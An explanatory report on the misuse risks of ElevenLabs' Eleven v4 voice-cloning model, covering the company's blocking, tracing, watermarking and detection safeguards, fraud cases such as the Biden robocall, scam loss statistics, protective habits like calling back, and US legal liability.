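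ElevenLabs now says on its *Safety* page that it blocks celebrity and other high-risk voices, but it does not name them. Blocking depends on a limited list and imperfect automated matching, so it misses some attempts and does not protect most private individuals. It may also prevent a man who happens to sound like a presidential candidate from cloning his own voice.

There is some evidence that the block works in practice. Sync, which sells lip-syncing software and uses ElevenLabs for speech, has a help article titled *Why am I getting "The voice may violate ElevenLabs Terms of Service"*. It says that ElevenLabs automatically flags harmful content and the voices of famous people, and that the resulting error prevents the customer from generating audio. The block therefore sometimes stops people, including those who have never visited ElevenLabs' website. It is unknown how many attempts get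 past it.

In April 2026, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked Staniszewski how many attempts to clone a no-go voice ElevenLabs had detected, how many it had stopped in real time, and how many had succeeded. She also asked how many users it had banned for scams and how it kept them from returning. ElevenLabs doesn't seem to have published its answers.

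### Monitoring, tracing and bans

ElevenLabs can examine what users ask a clone to say. The company monitors its platform with AI classifiers, human reviewers and internal investigations, and it takes reports from the public and outside organisations. It could refuse a text before generating any audio, or review the request later and act against the account. It doesn't publish how often it does either.

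Text alone is often weak evidence of misuse. "Mum, I've had an accident and I need money" could come from a fraudster or from someone writing a television drama. Refusing every such sentence would block legitimate fiction, but allowing them all would let fraud through. ElevenLabs says it considers context, including the purpose of the content, but it often has to infer that purpose from the same few sentences.

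The amount of audio also makes human review difficult. In January 2024, Staniszewski told Murphy and colleagues that five of his 40 employees worked on content moderation. The company had generated more than 100 years of audio (about 876,000 hours) in the previous 12 months. If each moderator had listened for 1,800 hours a year, together they would have heard 9,000 hours, about 1% of the total. Staniszewski also said that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive. If the other 1% of uses produced 1% of the audio, that would be a year of continuous speech. The company has grown a great deal since then, and most of the checking must be automatic.

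Tracing comes later still, after someone has found a suspicious clip. The Biden robocall is the best-documented case. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, analysed the call and concluded that its maker had almost certainly used ElevenLabs. Within days, ElevenLabs had traced the audio to an account and suspended it, an anonymous source told Murphy and colleagues. That was fast, but thousands of voters had already received the call, and it was an outside company that had recognised the technology. Most frauds against private individuals don't receive this kind of forensic analysis.

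ElevenLabs doesn't explain how it matches a clip to an account. It might search its logs for the words in the clip or compare the sound with stored audio. It might also use the hidden mark that it began adding to its audio in 2026. Fletcher writes in the announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, that every file gets its own pattern, which could in principle point to a single request.

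ElevenLabs' response to a successful trace depends on how serious the case is. The company can issue a warning, remove the voice or ban the account, and it says it refers criminal activity to law enforcement. A ban stops further use of that account, but it keeps the person off the service only if ElevenLabs recognises them when they sign up again. In the robocall case, it wasn't clear whether the company had given the user's payment details to the New Hampshire authorities.

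ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, last updated on 9 October 2026, applies to what customers upload, what they generate and what they do with it afterwards. It also covers people who use ElevenLabs through a reseller or another company's product, and offline use under a written agreement. Even a failed attempt to break the rules counts as a violation. Government bodies, including police forces and courts, need written approval before using the service. ElevenLabs reserves the right to give information to the authorities when the law requires it or when it sees a serious risk of offline harm.

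Anyone who thinks a user has cloned their voice without permission can file a dedicated report, and users can appeal enforcement decisions. ElevenLabs says on its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page that it gives affected users the reason for a restriction and will publish transparency reports with information on moderation. Those reports would be a good place for the figures Hassan requested.

### The classifier and the watermark

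A trace can only start if someone suspects that a clip came from ElevenLabs. In 2023 the company released its AI Speech Classifier, a program trained to recognise speech generated by ElevenLabs. It analyses up to the first minute of an uploaded file and returns the probability that the speech came from ElevenLabs. This result is an educated guess, because the classifier has no hidden signal to detect.

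ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* gives the classifier's precision as 99% and its recall as 80% on unmodified audio. The recall figure means that it misses one in five ElevenLabs clips. The precision figure means that 99% of the clips it flags are from ElevenLabs, but this depends on the proportion of ElevenLabs clips in the test.

ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier* probably doesn't recognise audio from Eleven v4 reliably. In 2025, ElevenLabs warned on the classifier's page that the tool didn't reliably classify audio from v3. In a help article from before the launch of v4, ElevenLabs says the classifier works only with older text-to-speech models. The current page advertises v4 in a banner but no longer carries a warning about any model. Someone who uploads a suspicious voice message and gets a low score could easily be reassured without good reason.

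For newer audio, ElevenLabs relies on SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. As the speech is generated, SynthID adds a quiet pattern at frequencies where louder sounds mask it, and a detector can then look for that pattern. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the company began watermarking free users' speech in June 2026 and planned to cover every plan and audio product during July. If it kept to that schedule, v4's output has carried the watermark since the model launched in September. ElevenLabs doesn't explicitly confirm this for v4, but any customer could check by uploading a newly made clip.

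ElevenLabs combines both methods in the Audio Detector, a free tool that requires users to sign in. It looks for a watermark first and falls back on the classifier. The detector recognises only ElevenLabs' own watermarks. Google supplies the watermarking technology, but ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* says that Google's SynthID tools can't yet read ElevenLabs' watermarks. A negative result doesn't show that a voice is real, because the clip might come from another provider, an open-weight model or an ElevenLabs model from before June 2026. Many honest advertisements use ElevenLabs voices, so a positive result doesn't prove wrongdoing.

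### Compression and telephone calls

Compression is a difficult test for a watermark because formats such as MP3 save space partly by discarding sounds that listeners can't hear, and the watermark is meant to be inaudible. Fletcher writes that SynthID survives compression, trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type. Fletcher also reports a high detection rate and few false alarms, but gives no numbers.

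Fletcher doesn't mention telephone calls. The watermark may survive the loss of high frequencies on a phone line and the further compression of a recorded call, but ElevenLabs hasn't published a test of this.

The classifier's record on phone audio is poor. When Bloomberg's reporters uploaded a recording of the Biden robocall, it gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Pindrop then removed background noise and silence, and the classifier rated the cleaned version an 84% match. For its own analysis, Pindrop cut the audio into 155 quarter-second pieces and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. Recovering this much from a bad recording takes time and expertise that someone who has just received a call doesn't have.

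ElevenLabs also uses signed records called Content Credentials, a system from the standards body C2PA. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares such a record to a tamper-evident packet that travels with a file. The record can state who created the file and whether AI was involved, and its digital signature helps software detect later changes to that information. It contains more information than a watermark but is easier to lose. OpenAI, which also uses both watermarks and Content Credentials, warns that platforms, editing tools and file conversions can remove the record.

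A phone call transmits only the sound, so the person answering never receives the record. Live speech may lack a record even before it reaches a phone line. Deepdub, a dubbing company, doesn't attach Content Credentials to speech from its API because streamed audio often has nowhere to put them. Fletcher hopes the watermark could eventually help people restore a lost record, because the watermark is part of the sound.

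### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that works well on phone calls would raise mostly false alarms if fakes were rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a phone company checks every call with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real calls, and that one call in 1,000 is fake. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are fake and 99,900 are real. The detector flags

100 × 0.95 = 95 fake calls, and

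99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998 real calls.

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are correct, or about 4.5%. The general formula is

P(fake | alarm) = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where d is the share of fakes that the detector catches, f is the share of real calls that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all calls that are fake.

Catching more fakes would barely help, since even a detector that caught all 100 would be right in only 4.8% of its alarms. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% of real calls to about 0.1% before half the alarms were correct. If the phone company interrupted every flagged call with a warning, customers would soon learn to ignore it.

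The same detector is much more useful where fakes are common. If a bank ran it only on calls requesting large transfers to new accounts, and one in 20 of those calls were fake, about 71% of its alarms would be correct. The bank could reasonably respond to an alarm by phoning the customer on a known number.

ElevenLabs' figure of 99% precision has the same limitation. If half the clips in its test came from ElevenLabs, the classifier must have wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the others. If only one clip in 100 came from ElevenLabs, about half the clips flagged by the same classifier would be from ElevenLabs.

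### Access through another company

Many people use ElevenLabs' models without an ElevenLabs account. Scenario offers v4 through its own service, and Cloudflare's *Eleven v3* shows developers how to generate speech with that older model using a Cloudflare account and key. ElevenLabs may then see only that the request came from Cloudflare, while Cloudflare knows which customer sent it.

Tracing a clip then requires ElevenLabs to identify the company that requested the audio, and that company to search its own records for the customer. The trace fails if the company doesn't keep records or doesn't know who its customers are. The watermark should still be in the audio, because ElevenLabs adds it during generation, but it may identify only the company.

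ElevenLabs can still refuse particular voices, as Sync's customers have found. Suspending a user is harder when ElevenLabs knows only the intermediary's account, because it must either ask the intermediary to remove the offender or cut off all of the intermediary's customers. This problem doesn't arise when a customer connects their own ElevenLabs key to another service, because the requests are then tied to the customer's own account.

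### Private deployments

Some customers can run ElevenLabs models without sending their requests to the company. A hospital or bank may not want recordings of its callers on somebody else's servers, so ElevenLabs offers to install models in the customer's own account with Amazon's or Google's cloud service. In that setup, ElevenLabs says, "we cannot access your data or logs". This is good for the callers' privacy, but ElevenLabs then can't read the texts, notice a suspicious pattern or work out which employee generated a clip.

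The customer can still do these things if it keeps its own logs. Police investigating a clip from a bank's private system would have to go to the bank, and if the culprit ran that system, the culprit would have the evidence. ElevenLabs would know which organisations had bought a private deployment, and its policy still applies under the written agreement. But it would have to learn of a violation from somebody else, and it may have no technical way to disable a particular voice.

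It is unclear whether privately deployed models add the watermark. If they do, a detector could show that the speech came from an ElevenLabs model, but ElevenLabs would have no record of the request that produced it.

For now, this gap doesn't seem to affect v4. ElevenLabs lists its v2 and v2.5 speech models for private deployment, but not v4. It also offers early access to a version that runs in customers' own data centres, where an outside connection is optional, according to *On-prem deployment for enterprise voice AI*. Another version works offline on devices such as cars. If v4 joins these products, it will still be closed in the sense that customers may not publish the model, but ElevenLabs will no longer see every request.

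### Closed and open-weight models

The case for keeping a model like v4 closed can be set out as follows.

Premise 1: The provider of a closed model can see requests, refuse them and trace them, while the developer of an open-weight model can't.

Premise 2: The provider uses these powers well enough to prevent a significant amount of harm.

Premise 3: Many of the people it stops won't switch to an open-weight model that serves them equally well.

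Conclusion: Offering v4 as a closed service causes less harm than letting everyone download it.

Premise 1 is true of ordinary accounts, less true of resellers and mostly false of private deployments. Premise 2 is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. ElevenLabs can demonstrably suspend an account and block a voice, but without figures on bans, missed attempts and returning offenders, outsiders can't tell how much harm this prevents.

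Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because capable open-weight models already exist and need no more audio than v4 does. Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and Coqui's older XTTS needs about six. Fish Audio recommends 10 to 30 seconds for s2-pro, which came first for likeness in Hume AI's ranking, well ahead of Eleven v3. Someone banned by ElevenLabs could therefore move to a model that may copy voices just as well. A developer also can't take back an open-weight model, and people still use XTTS even though Coqui shut down in early 2024.

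Running such a model requires suitable hardware and some patience with software, which will put off some people, but perhaps not many. Hassan's letter quotes the security firm NCC Group's finding that real-time voice cloning is accessible "to those with even limited technical and financial means".

However, people who misuse voice cloning often seem to prefer convenience. Siwei Lyu, a professor who specialises in deepfakes, told Murphy and colleagues in 2024 that ElevenLabs' classifier was among the first he checked when tracing fake audio, because the company's software was so commonly used. This supports the third premise, since open-weight cloning models that left no record with a provider were already available, and many people evidently didn't go to the trouble of using them.

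But it also supports the main objection to the closed service, that a cheap and simple product brings cloning to people who would never have installed a model themselves. Suppose ElevenLabs' controls stopped 80% of attempted misuse, but the convenience of the service led to ten times as many attempts. Twice as much misuse would then succeed as without the service. These numbers are invented, and the real service could increase or reduce misuse. The example shows that a closed v4 can be safer than an open v4 and still lead to more fraud than no v4 at all.

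In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could clone a voice from a fifteen-second sample, but limited it to a small group of partners because of the risk of misuse. The public still had access to voice cloning, because ElevenLabs and others continued to sell it and open-weight models kept improving. OpenAI's decision may have kept one more easy tool off the market for a while, a modest benefit. OpenAI now sells custom voices to approved customers and adds SynthID watermarks to supported audio.

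Keeping v4 closed is probably somewhat safer than releasing its weights, mainly because careless and impulsive users leave records that can be traced to them. This advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve.

Closed services also have drawbacks for people who depend on them. A patient who speaks through a clone could lose her voice because of a mistaken ban, an unpaid bill or a change of policy. Even her private jokes with her husband pass through a company's filters. ElevenLabs acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users. The patient can appeal, but she needs to talk in the meantime. If her family has kept the original recordings, they can make another clone with a different service or with an open-weight model on a home computer.

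## Impersonation and fraud

A fraudster can use a cloned voice to ask a mother for bail money or an employee for a bank transfer. People have also used clones to get past a bank's voice check, fake statements by politicians and humiliate people they know. A model that works from ten seconds of speech makes some of these uses much easier and others no easier, depending mostly on how much of the impersonated person's speech was already available.

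### Which harms a short sample makes easier

In a false emergency call, the fraudster pretends to be a relative in trouble. According to the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, the caller usually says that the money is for bail, a lawyer or medical bills, that it has to arrive immediately, and that nobody else may know, perhaps claiming that a judge has imposed a gag order. The fraud is older than voice cloning, but a cloned voice makes it more convincing. A ten-second minimum could matter most for this harm, because the imitated relative is usually a private individual who may have left very little speech online.

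The lower minimum makes less difference to fraud that relies on false instructions to employees, because the people worth imitating tend to speak in public. The directors of a large company give interviews and address shareholders, so a fraudster would have had plenty of audio under the old limits too. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the finance director and several colleagues were all fakes. The lower minimum does increase the risk for firms like a small builder whose owner may appear only in one short advertisement.

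Some banks identify telephone customers partly by their voice. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used ElevenLabs to clone his voice from a few minutes of speech, then used the clone to get into his own account at a British bank. His test showed that a cloned voice could pass the check, but not that ten seconds of audio would have been enough to make one. A bank's software compares voices more consistently than a frightened parent does, and a thief would normally also need other details about the customer.

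Faking a public figure's voice never required the ability to clone from a short sample, because almost anyone famous enough to be worth impersonating, such as a president or a television presenter, has hours of clear speech online.

Harassers seldom needed voice cloning to work from shorter clips, because they often know the victim. A former partner may have years of voice messages. In January 2024, a recording spread in Maryland in which a school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police concluded that it was an AI fake and charged the school's athletic director. Cloning from shorter clips mainly helps a harasser who has never met the victim and has found only one brief recording.

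### The Biden robocall

The best-documented misuse of an ElevenLabs clone was a recorded call imitating President Biden's voice, sent to New Hampshire voters on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. The call used "malarkey", one of Biden's favourite words, and told Democrats to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting then. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was campaigning for Biden, so people who rang back reached her. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls were made.

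Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the recording. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the nomination, but Phillips' campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer paid $150 to Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, who made the audio with ElevenLabs. Carpenter told reporters that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him a dollar, and that he hadn't known how Kramer would use the audio. Kramer later said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

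The evidence about the tool is unusually good because Carpenter's account, Pindrop's analysis and ElevenLabs' reported trace all agree, and few frauds against private individuals produce even one of these.

Nobody has established how many voters stayed at home because of the calls. Biden wasn't on the ballot but won easily with write-in votes. Regulators later penalised Kramer and a telephone company that carried the calls.

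A ten-second minimum would have made no difference to Carpenter, who could choose from decades of Biden's speeches. The call was a recording and needed no live replies, so a model as fast as v4 Turbo would not have helped either. The call was possible because cloning was already cheap and simple in January 2024.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, several wealthy Italians received calls from someone who sounded like the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced and froze. In June 2025, an impostor posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime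 Complaint Center, lists two public warnings in 2025 about impersonation of senior US officials.

The State Department described the Rubio messages as AI-generated. In the Crosetto case, the main evidence that the voice was cloned is how it sounded to the people who answered the calls. No one seems to have publicly identified the tool used in either case, and far more than a minute of each man's speech was already public.

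The family cases are harder to assess. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell of Florida paid $15,000 after a call from a crying woman. She was certain that she recognized her daughter's cry. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) reports that Deborah Del Mastro heard what sounded like her daughter's terrified voice and spent five hours under the control of people who pretended to have kidnapped her daughter. Arshad's *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026), published in Fortune, describes a very similar case, possibly the same one.

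Both headlines present the use of AI as fact. A mother's recognition of her daughter's voice is evidence of cloning, but not proof. Crying and screaming hide much of what makes a voice distinctive, and fraudsters used human actors for such calls long before cloning was practical. A parent who has just heard that her child is in danger is also in no state to compare voices. To establish that the voice was a clone, an analyst would need a recording of the call, and few people record their calls.

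Both articles appeared within four weeks of v4's release, but the calls may have happened before it. No public report seems to connect any fraud or impersonation to Eleven v4 so far. This is only weak reassurance, because the model has been on sale for about ten weeks and victims rarely learn which tool a fraudster used.

### What the official figures count

The FBI published its 2025 internet crime report on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The report was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. The FBI received 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $21 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime.

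The FBI labels any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence "AI related", whatever the AI did and whether or not the complainant was right about it. The total therefore includes complaints about chatbots that wrote love letters and celebrity videos that advertised fake investments. It leaves out people who heard a clone and never suspected it. The FBI warns that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved.

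Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses, or 71%. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, accounts for $30 million, which is 1% of the $3.05 billion lost to this kind of fraud overall. The FBI lists both AI-written emails and cloned voices among the methods. The 135 business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. A few very large thefts could explain the difference.

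Victims reported losing over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, the FBI's term for false emergency calls. This is the figure most relevant to cloning from ten seconds of audio. The FBI mentions cloning in the same passage but doesn't make clear whether the $5 million covers only calls with a suspected clone. Even if all the calls involved one, they would account for less than 1% of the reported AI-related losses.

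Few people seem to report these calls. *Scams at a Glance* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2025) cites just over 195 complaints to the FBI about grandparent scams nationwide in the first nine months of 2023. The true number must be much higher, because many victims are too ashamed to report and others hang up and forget about it, but any estimate of how much higher would be a guess.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) puts losses to impostor scams in 2025 at $3.5 billion. This total covers every kind of impostor and every means of contact, including texts and email, and the FTC gives no separate figure for cloned voices. It says that some of the costliest cases begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, which doesn't require imitating a particular person. Complaints about government impostors rose by 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages about unpaid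 road tolls.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, reports that scams impersonating a list of well-known Australians, including the prime minister, caused losses of A$7.4 million in the year to June 2026. The figure is based on reports to Scamwatch, a government service. ASIC is mainly concerned with deepfake videos and networks of fake websites, and it doesn't count voice clones.

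| Body and period | Reported losses | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | $893 million | Complaints that mention AI in any role |
| FBI, 2025 | $30 million | Business email compromise that involved AI |
| FBI, 2025 | Over $5 million | False emergency calls, possibly including some without AI |
| FTC, 2025 | $3.5 billion | Impostor scams of every kind |
| ASIC, year to June 2026 | A$7.4 million | Online scams that used the most impersonated public figures |

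Headlines often present broader scam totals as voice-clone losses. ReverseAU's *AI Voice-Clone Scams Drive $2.18B in Australian Losses for 2025* is an extreme example. The A$2.18 billion is the total for all scams in Australia, including false invoices and stolen passwords, in the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). Tarre (2026) makes a smaller version of the same mistake in *AI voice cloning scams cost Australians AUD $25.8m*, since the article's text gives the A$25.8 million as losses from scam calls in general.

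### How much risk v4 adds

Rakt's headline about ten seconds of audio is alarming because it suggests an argument along these lines:

1. Most people have ten seconds of speech somewhere that a stranger can get it.
2. A clone made from those ten seconds convinces people who know the speaker.
3. Almost anyone can afford to make one.
4. ElevenLabs' safeguards miss some of the people who intend harm.
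5. So v4 will lead to more fraud.

The first step is probably true in countries where most people use social media. Dominique Carlon, an AI expert at Swinburne University of Technology whom Tarre quotes, lists social media posts and voicemail greetings among the places where scammers find voices. But plenty of people also have a full minute of speech online, and a lower minimum changes nothing for them. It matters only for people who have at least ten seconds and less than a minute. If F(t) is the share of people with at least t seconds of usable speech within a stranger's reach, this group is

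F(10) − F(60).

Nobody seems to have measured how many people have at least ten seconds of public speech but less than a minute. The number is probably small, because public speech is very unevenly spread. People who post videos pass a minute within a few posts, while people who never do may have nothing. Those in between may have only a voicemail greeting or a few sentences in someone else's wedding video. Children and elderly people may be over-represented in this group, which is worrying even if it is small.

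The group is smaller still if ElevenLabs accepted less than a minute before v4, as it may well have done.

No direct evidence supports the second step, because the published listening experiments used strangers. But a clone on the telephone doesn't have to fool a careful listener. Carlon points out that a call happens in real time, so people often act before they can check.

A subscription costs only a few dollars a month, so most scammers could afford one. AARP, the American organisation for older people, quotes Pindrop's chief executive as saying that eight years earlier a scammer needed 20 hours of recordings to clone a voice. Nearly all of the fall from 20 hours to ten seconds happened before v4.

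The fourth step is true as well, as the Consumer Reports test and the Biden robocall showed.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion follows only if fraudsters couldn't already do the same thing about as well. This is the weakest part of the argument. Hiya, a company that sells call protection, quotes a March 2023 FTC alert warning that a scammer needed only "a short audio clip" of a family member. Microsoft had described VALL-E two months earlier, and capable open-weight models are now free to download.

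Commercial websites are more convenient than open-weight models. This is a good argument against cheap commercial cloning in general but a weak one against v4 in particular, because ElevenLabs already offered such a website when Carpenter made his recording for a dollar.

Fraud also works without clones: in the FBI's figures, 99% of the losses from business email compromise came from complaints that didn't mention AI. But those figures don't measure how much a clone helps when someone uses one. A grandfather who would hang up on a stranger may stay on the line for a voice he knows. The marketing professor Arshad interviewed, who studies voice and persuasion, says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences.

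Urgency may also matter more than how closely the voice matches the real person's. *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (CyberSec24, 2026) summarises a November 2026 FTC warning about callers who create panic, demand secrecy and ask for money by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card. These tactics work with any voice of roughly the right age and sex. No published experiment seems to have separated the effect of urgency from that of likeness, and one would be hard to run ethically because the researchers would have to frighten people.

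If urgency persuades victims more than the likeness of the voice does, a mediocre clone is good enough. Any improvement in likeness would then make v4 only slightly more dangerous than its predecessor, but a clone made from ten seconds of audio would be nearly as dangerous as one made from two minutes.

The emotional range and speed of v4 are a more serious worry than how little audio it needs. Staniszewski and Dabkowski open their announcement with "I need you to stay calm", which a doctor would say gently to a patient and a game character might shout. A model that can perform that line both ways, in a voice cloned from calm speech, can presumably also perform panic. Turbo adds replies fast enough for conversation. Earlier clones were more likely to sound flat or leave an awkward pause.

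An example with invented numbers shows why this could matter more than the ten seconds. Suppose 1,000 people each have a relative who receives a false emergency call. Of the 1,000, 700 have a minute of speech within reach and 100 have between ten seconds and a minute. A clone made from a minute convinces 40% of relatives and one made from ten seconds convinces 30%. With a one-minute limit, clones convince

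700 × 0.40 = 280 relatives.

Lowering the limit to ten seconds adds

100 × 0.30 = 30 relatives.

If better acting also raises the success of the one-minute clones from 40% to 45%, that adds

700 × 0.05 = 35 relatives.

A modest improvement in cloning the voices of the many people with plenty of available audio can matter more than becoming able to clone the few with very little. If the group in between were larger, being able to clone new voices would matter more.

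Loss figures don't yet show whether cloning has increased fraud. Reported losses to impostor scams in the United States rose by nearly 20% in 2025. Among people who reported any kind of fraud to the FTC, the share who had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, which could mean that scams are becoming more convincing, though other changes might also explain it. In Australia, reports of scam phone calls were 73.7% lower in 2025 than in 2021, even though cloning became cheap during those years, according to the telecommunications industry's contribution to the National Anti-Scam Centre's report. The industry credits call blocking, which may well have hidden an increase in cloned calls. The Centre also recorded 17% lower losses through Scamwatch in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

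All of these numbers predate v4. The ten-second minimum on its own probably adds little to the risk of fraud. The emotional range and speed may add more, especially in false emergency calls, but no one has measured either effect.

### Calling back and family words

The most useful protections work even when the listener can't tell a clone from a person. Someone who gets a frightening call in a relative's voice can hang up and call the relative on a number they already have, which reaches the relative's own phone however good the clone is. *AI Voice Scams* (2024), a notice from the City of Bloomington, Minnesota, recommends this for any call for help, and Carlon gives similar advice.

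Calling back fails if the relative doesn't pick up, and a fraudster may claim that the phone is broken or that the police have taken it. The next step is to ring somebody who would know where the relative is, such as a flatmate or a sister, even though the fraudster asked for secrecy.

A family word is a word or phrase that relatives agree on in advance and ask for when a call seems suspicious. Bloomington advises hanging up on a caller who doesn't know it, and Arshad's professor recommends that every family have one. The word shouldn't be a pet's name or anything else that appears on social media. Its main advantage over calling back is that it works when the relative really is calling from a borrowed phone.

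There is little evidence that family code words work. There seems to be no trial comparing families who have one with families who don't, and no count of how many people remember to ask for it. People forget passwords even when calm, so a frightened teenager who really has crashed the car might forget the word too. A wrong answer is therefore a reason to check in another way before refusing to help. A grandparent with dementia may not be able to use a code word.

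Asking something only the real person would know can help check a caller's identity without preparation. In July 2024, an executive at Ferrari received calls from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This is a single anecdote, but the question worked against an apparently convincing voice.

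Bloomington also tells people not to answer calls from unknown numbers. This would stop many frauds, but a real call from a hospital or a police station would probably also come from an unknown number. People are much less likely to miss a real call if they answer and watch for how the caller wants to be paid. No court takes bail in gift cards, so a request for them is a warning sign however familiar the voice is.

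Companies can make the same check compulsory, so that an employee who doubts the director's voice doesn't need the courage to question it. They can require a call to a known number and a second person's approval for large payments. Some evidence for such checks comes from email fraud. The FBI describes a city government in Oregon that sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account in 2025. The receiving bank already knew of an earlier theft through that account and asked the sending bank whether the instructions were valid. They weren't, and the sending bank recalled the money.

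Banks can likewise treat a matching voice as one sign among several of a customer's identity. If they also ask for confirmation in the banking app before moving money, a clone that passes the voice check gains the thief very little.

Someone who has already paid should contact their bank immediately. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion stolen in 3,900 cases of fraud of all kinds, and banks froze 58% of it. For victims aged 60 and over, the share was about half. These figures cover only cases in which the FBI started the process, so they don't represent all victims. A bank also can't freeze a gift card once the victim has read its numbers out over the phone.

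## What the law requires and who is liable

### What customers agree to

ElevenLabs' contract makes the customer responsible for having permission to clone a voice. Its *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), last updated on 9 October, allows customers to clone their own voice or "a voice you are authorized to share with us". Customers also guarantee that the clone "will not violate any rights of any person or entity". These terms apply outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK.

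A company that signs up is responsible for what its employees do with the service. Free accounts are for non-commercial use only, so an advertisement made with a free account breaks the contract even if the speaker has agreed to it. Sometime after February, ElevenLabs added a clause that makes customers responsible for reviewing the audio before they use or distribute it.

Although ElevenLabs monitors what customers make, it disclaims any duty to do so, which means that it hasn't promised them it will.

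Customers also give ElevenLabs a permanent licence to use their recordings, including any voice in them, to improve its services and develop new ones. They can opt out of having their content used for training, and ElevenLabs promises not to commercialise a customer's voice on its own without permission. A customer who uploads someone else's voice may be granting rights that the speaker never gave them. The customer can request the clone's deletion through their account, but the speaker has to file a report.

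An earlier version, ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) of 12 February, also contains an indemnity, which requires the customer to pay ElevenLabs' losses and legal fees if someone sues the company over the customer's content. ElevenLabs' own liability to the customer is limited to $100 or the customer's last 12 months of fees, whichever is greater. For a Starter customer paying $6 a month, the limit is $100. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024), a July version for Europe, requires the indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

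The speaker never accepted any of these terms, so neither the $100 limit nor the clause requiring private arbitration of most disputes should apply to her. If the law gives her a claim against ElevenLabs, she can take it to court. ElevenLabs could then demand the money from its customer under the indemnity, but the indemnity is worth very little if the customer is a fraudster who gave a false name.

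ElevenLabs has separate terms for businesses that build its speech into their own products. These businesses often know their users better than ElevenLabs does, which is a good reason to make them check their users' consent. The companies can agree on who pays for a mistake, but their agreement can't take away the speaker's rights.

### American rules on calls and impersonation

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled on 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Biden robocall, that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need prior consent to use such a voice in calls the Act restricts.

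The consent must come from the person receiving the call. A campaign that clones a senator's voice with her permission may still break the law if it calls people who never agreed to such calls. The ruling also applies to automated agents that hold a conversation, so a business needs its customers' consent to have a v4 Turbo agent call them.

Recipients can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple that if the caller knowingly broke the law. If every recipient had a valid claim, 5,000 calls would cost the caller $2.5 million, and 25,000 calls, the upper estimate for the Biden robocall, would cost $12.5 million. The real total could be much lower because some calls to landlines are exempt. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A judge could therefore disagree with the FCC's ruling, though it would be hard to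 argue that a synthetic voice isn't artificial.

The penalties after the Biden robocall had little to do with voice cloning. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, who commissioned the call, $6 million for transmitting a misleading caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to authenticate the caller ID properly. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The FCC did not penalize ElevenLabs over the call.

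A Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since April 2024, forbids impersonating governments and businesses and lets the agency seek civil penalties and refunds for victims. A fraudster who clones a finance director's voice to order a bank transfer breaks the rule because he is posing as an officer of a business. The rule doesn't cover a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice, though he is still committing fraud under other laws.

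In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether companies should be liable for providing tools that they know, or have reason to know, people are using for unlawful impersonation. That liability could have mattered a great deal to ElevenLabs, but the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted either change.

### State laws on voices

American states protect voices mainly through the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. Tennessee updated its version in 2024 with the ELVIS Act. The Tennessee right belongs to every individual, not only performers, though Tech Policy Press' *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act* describes the act as a ban on using AI to replicate artists' voices without consent.

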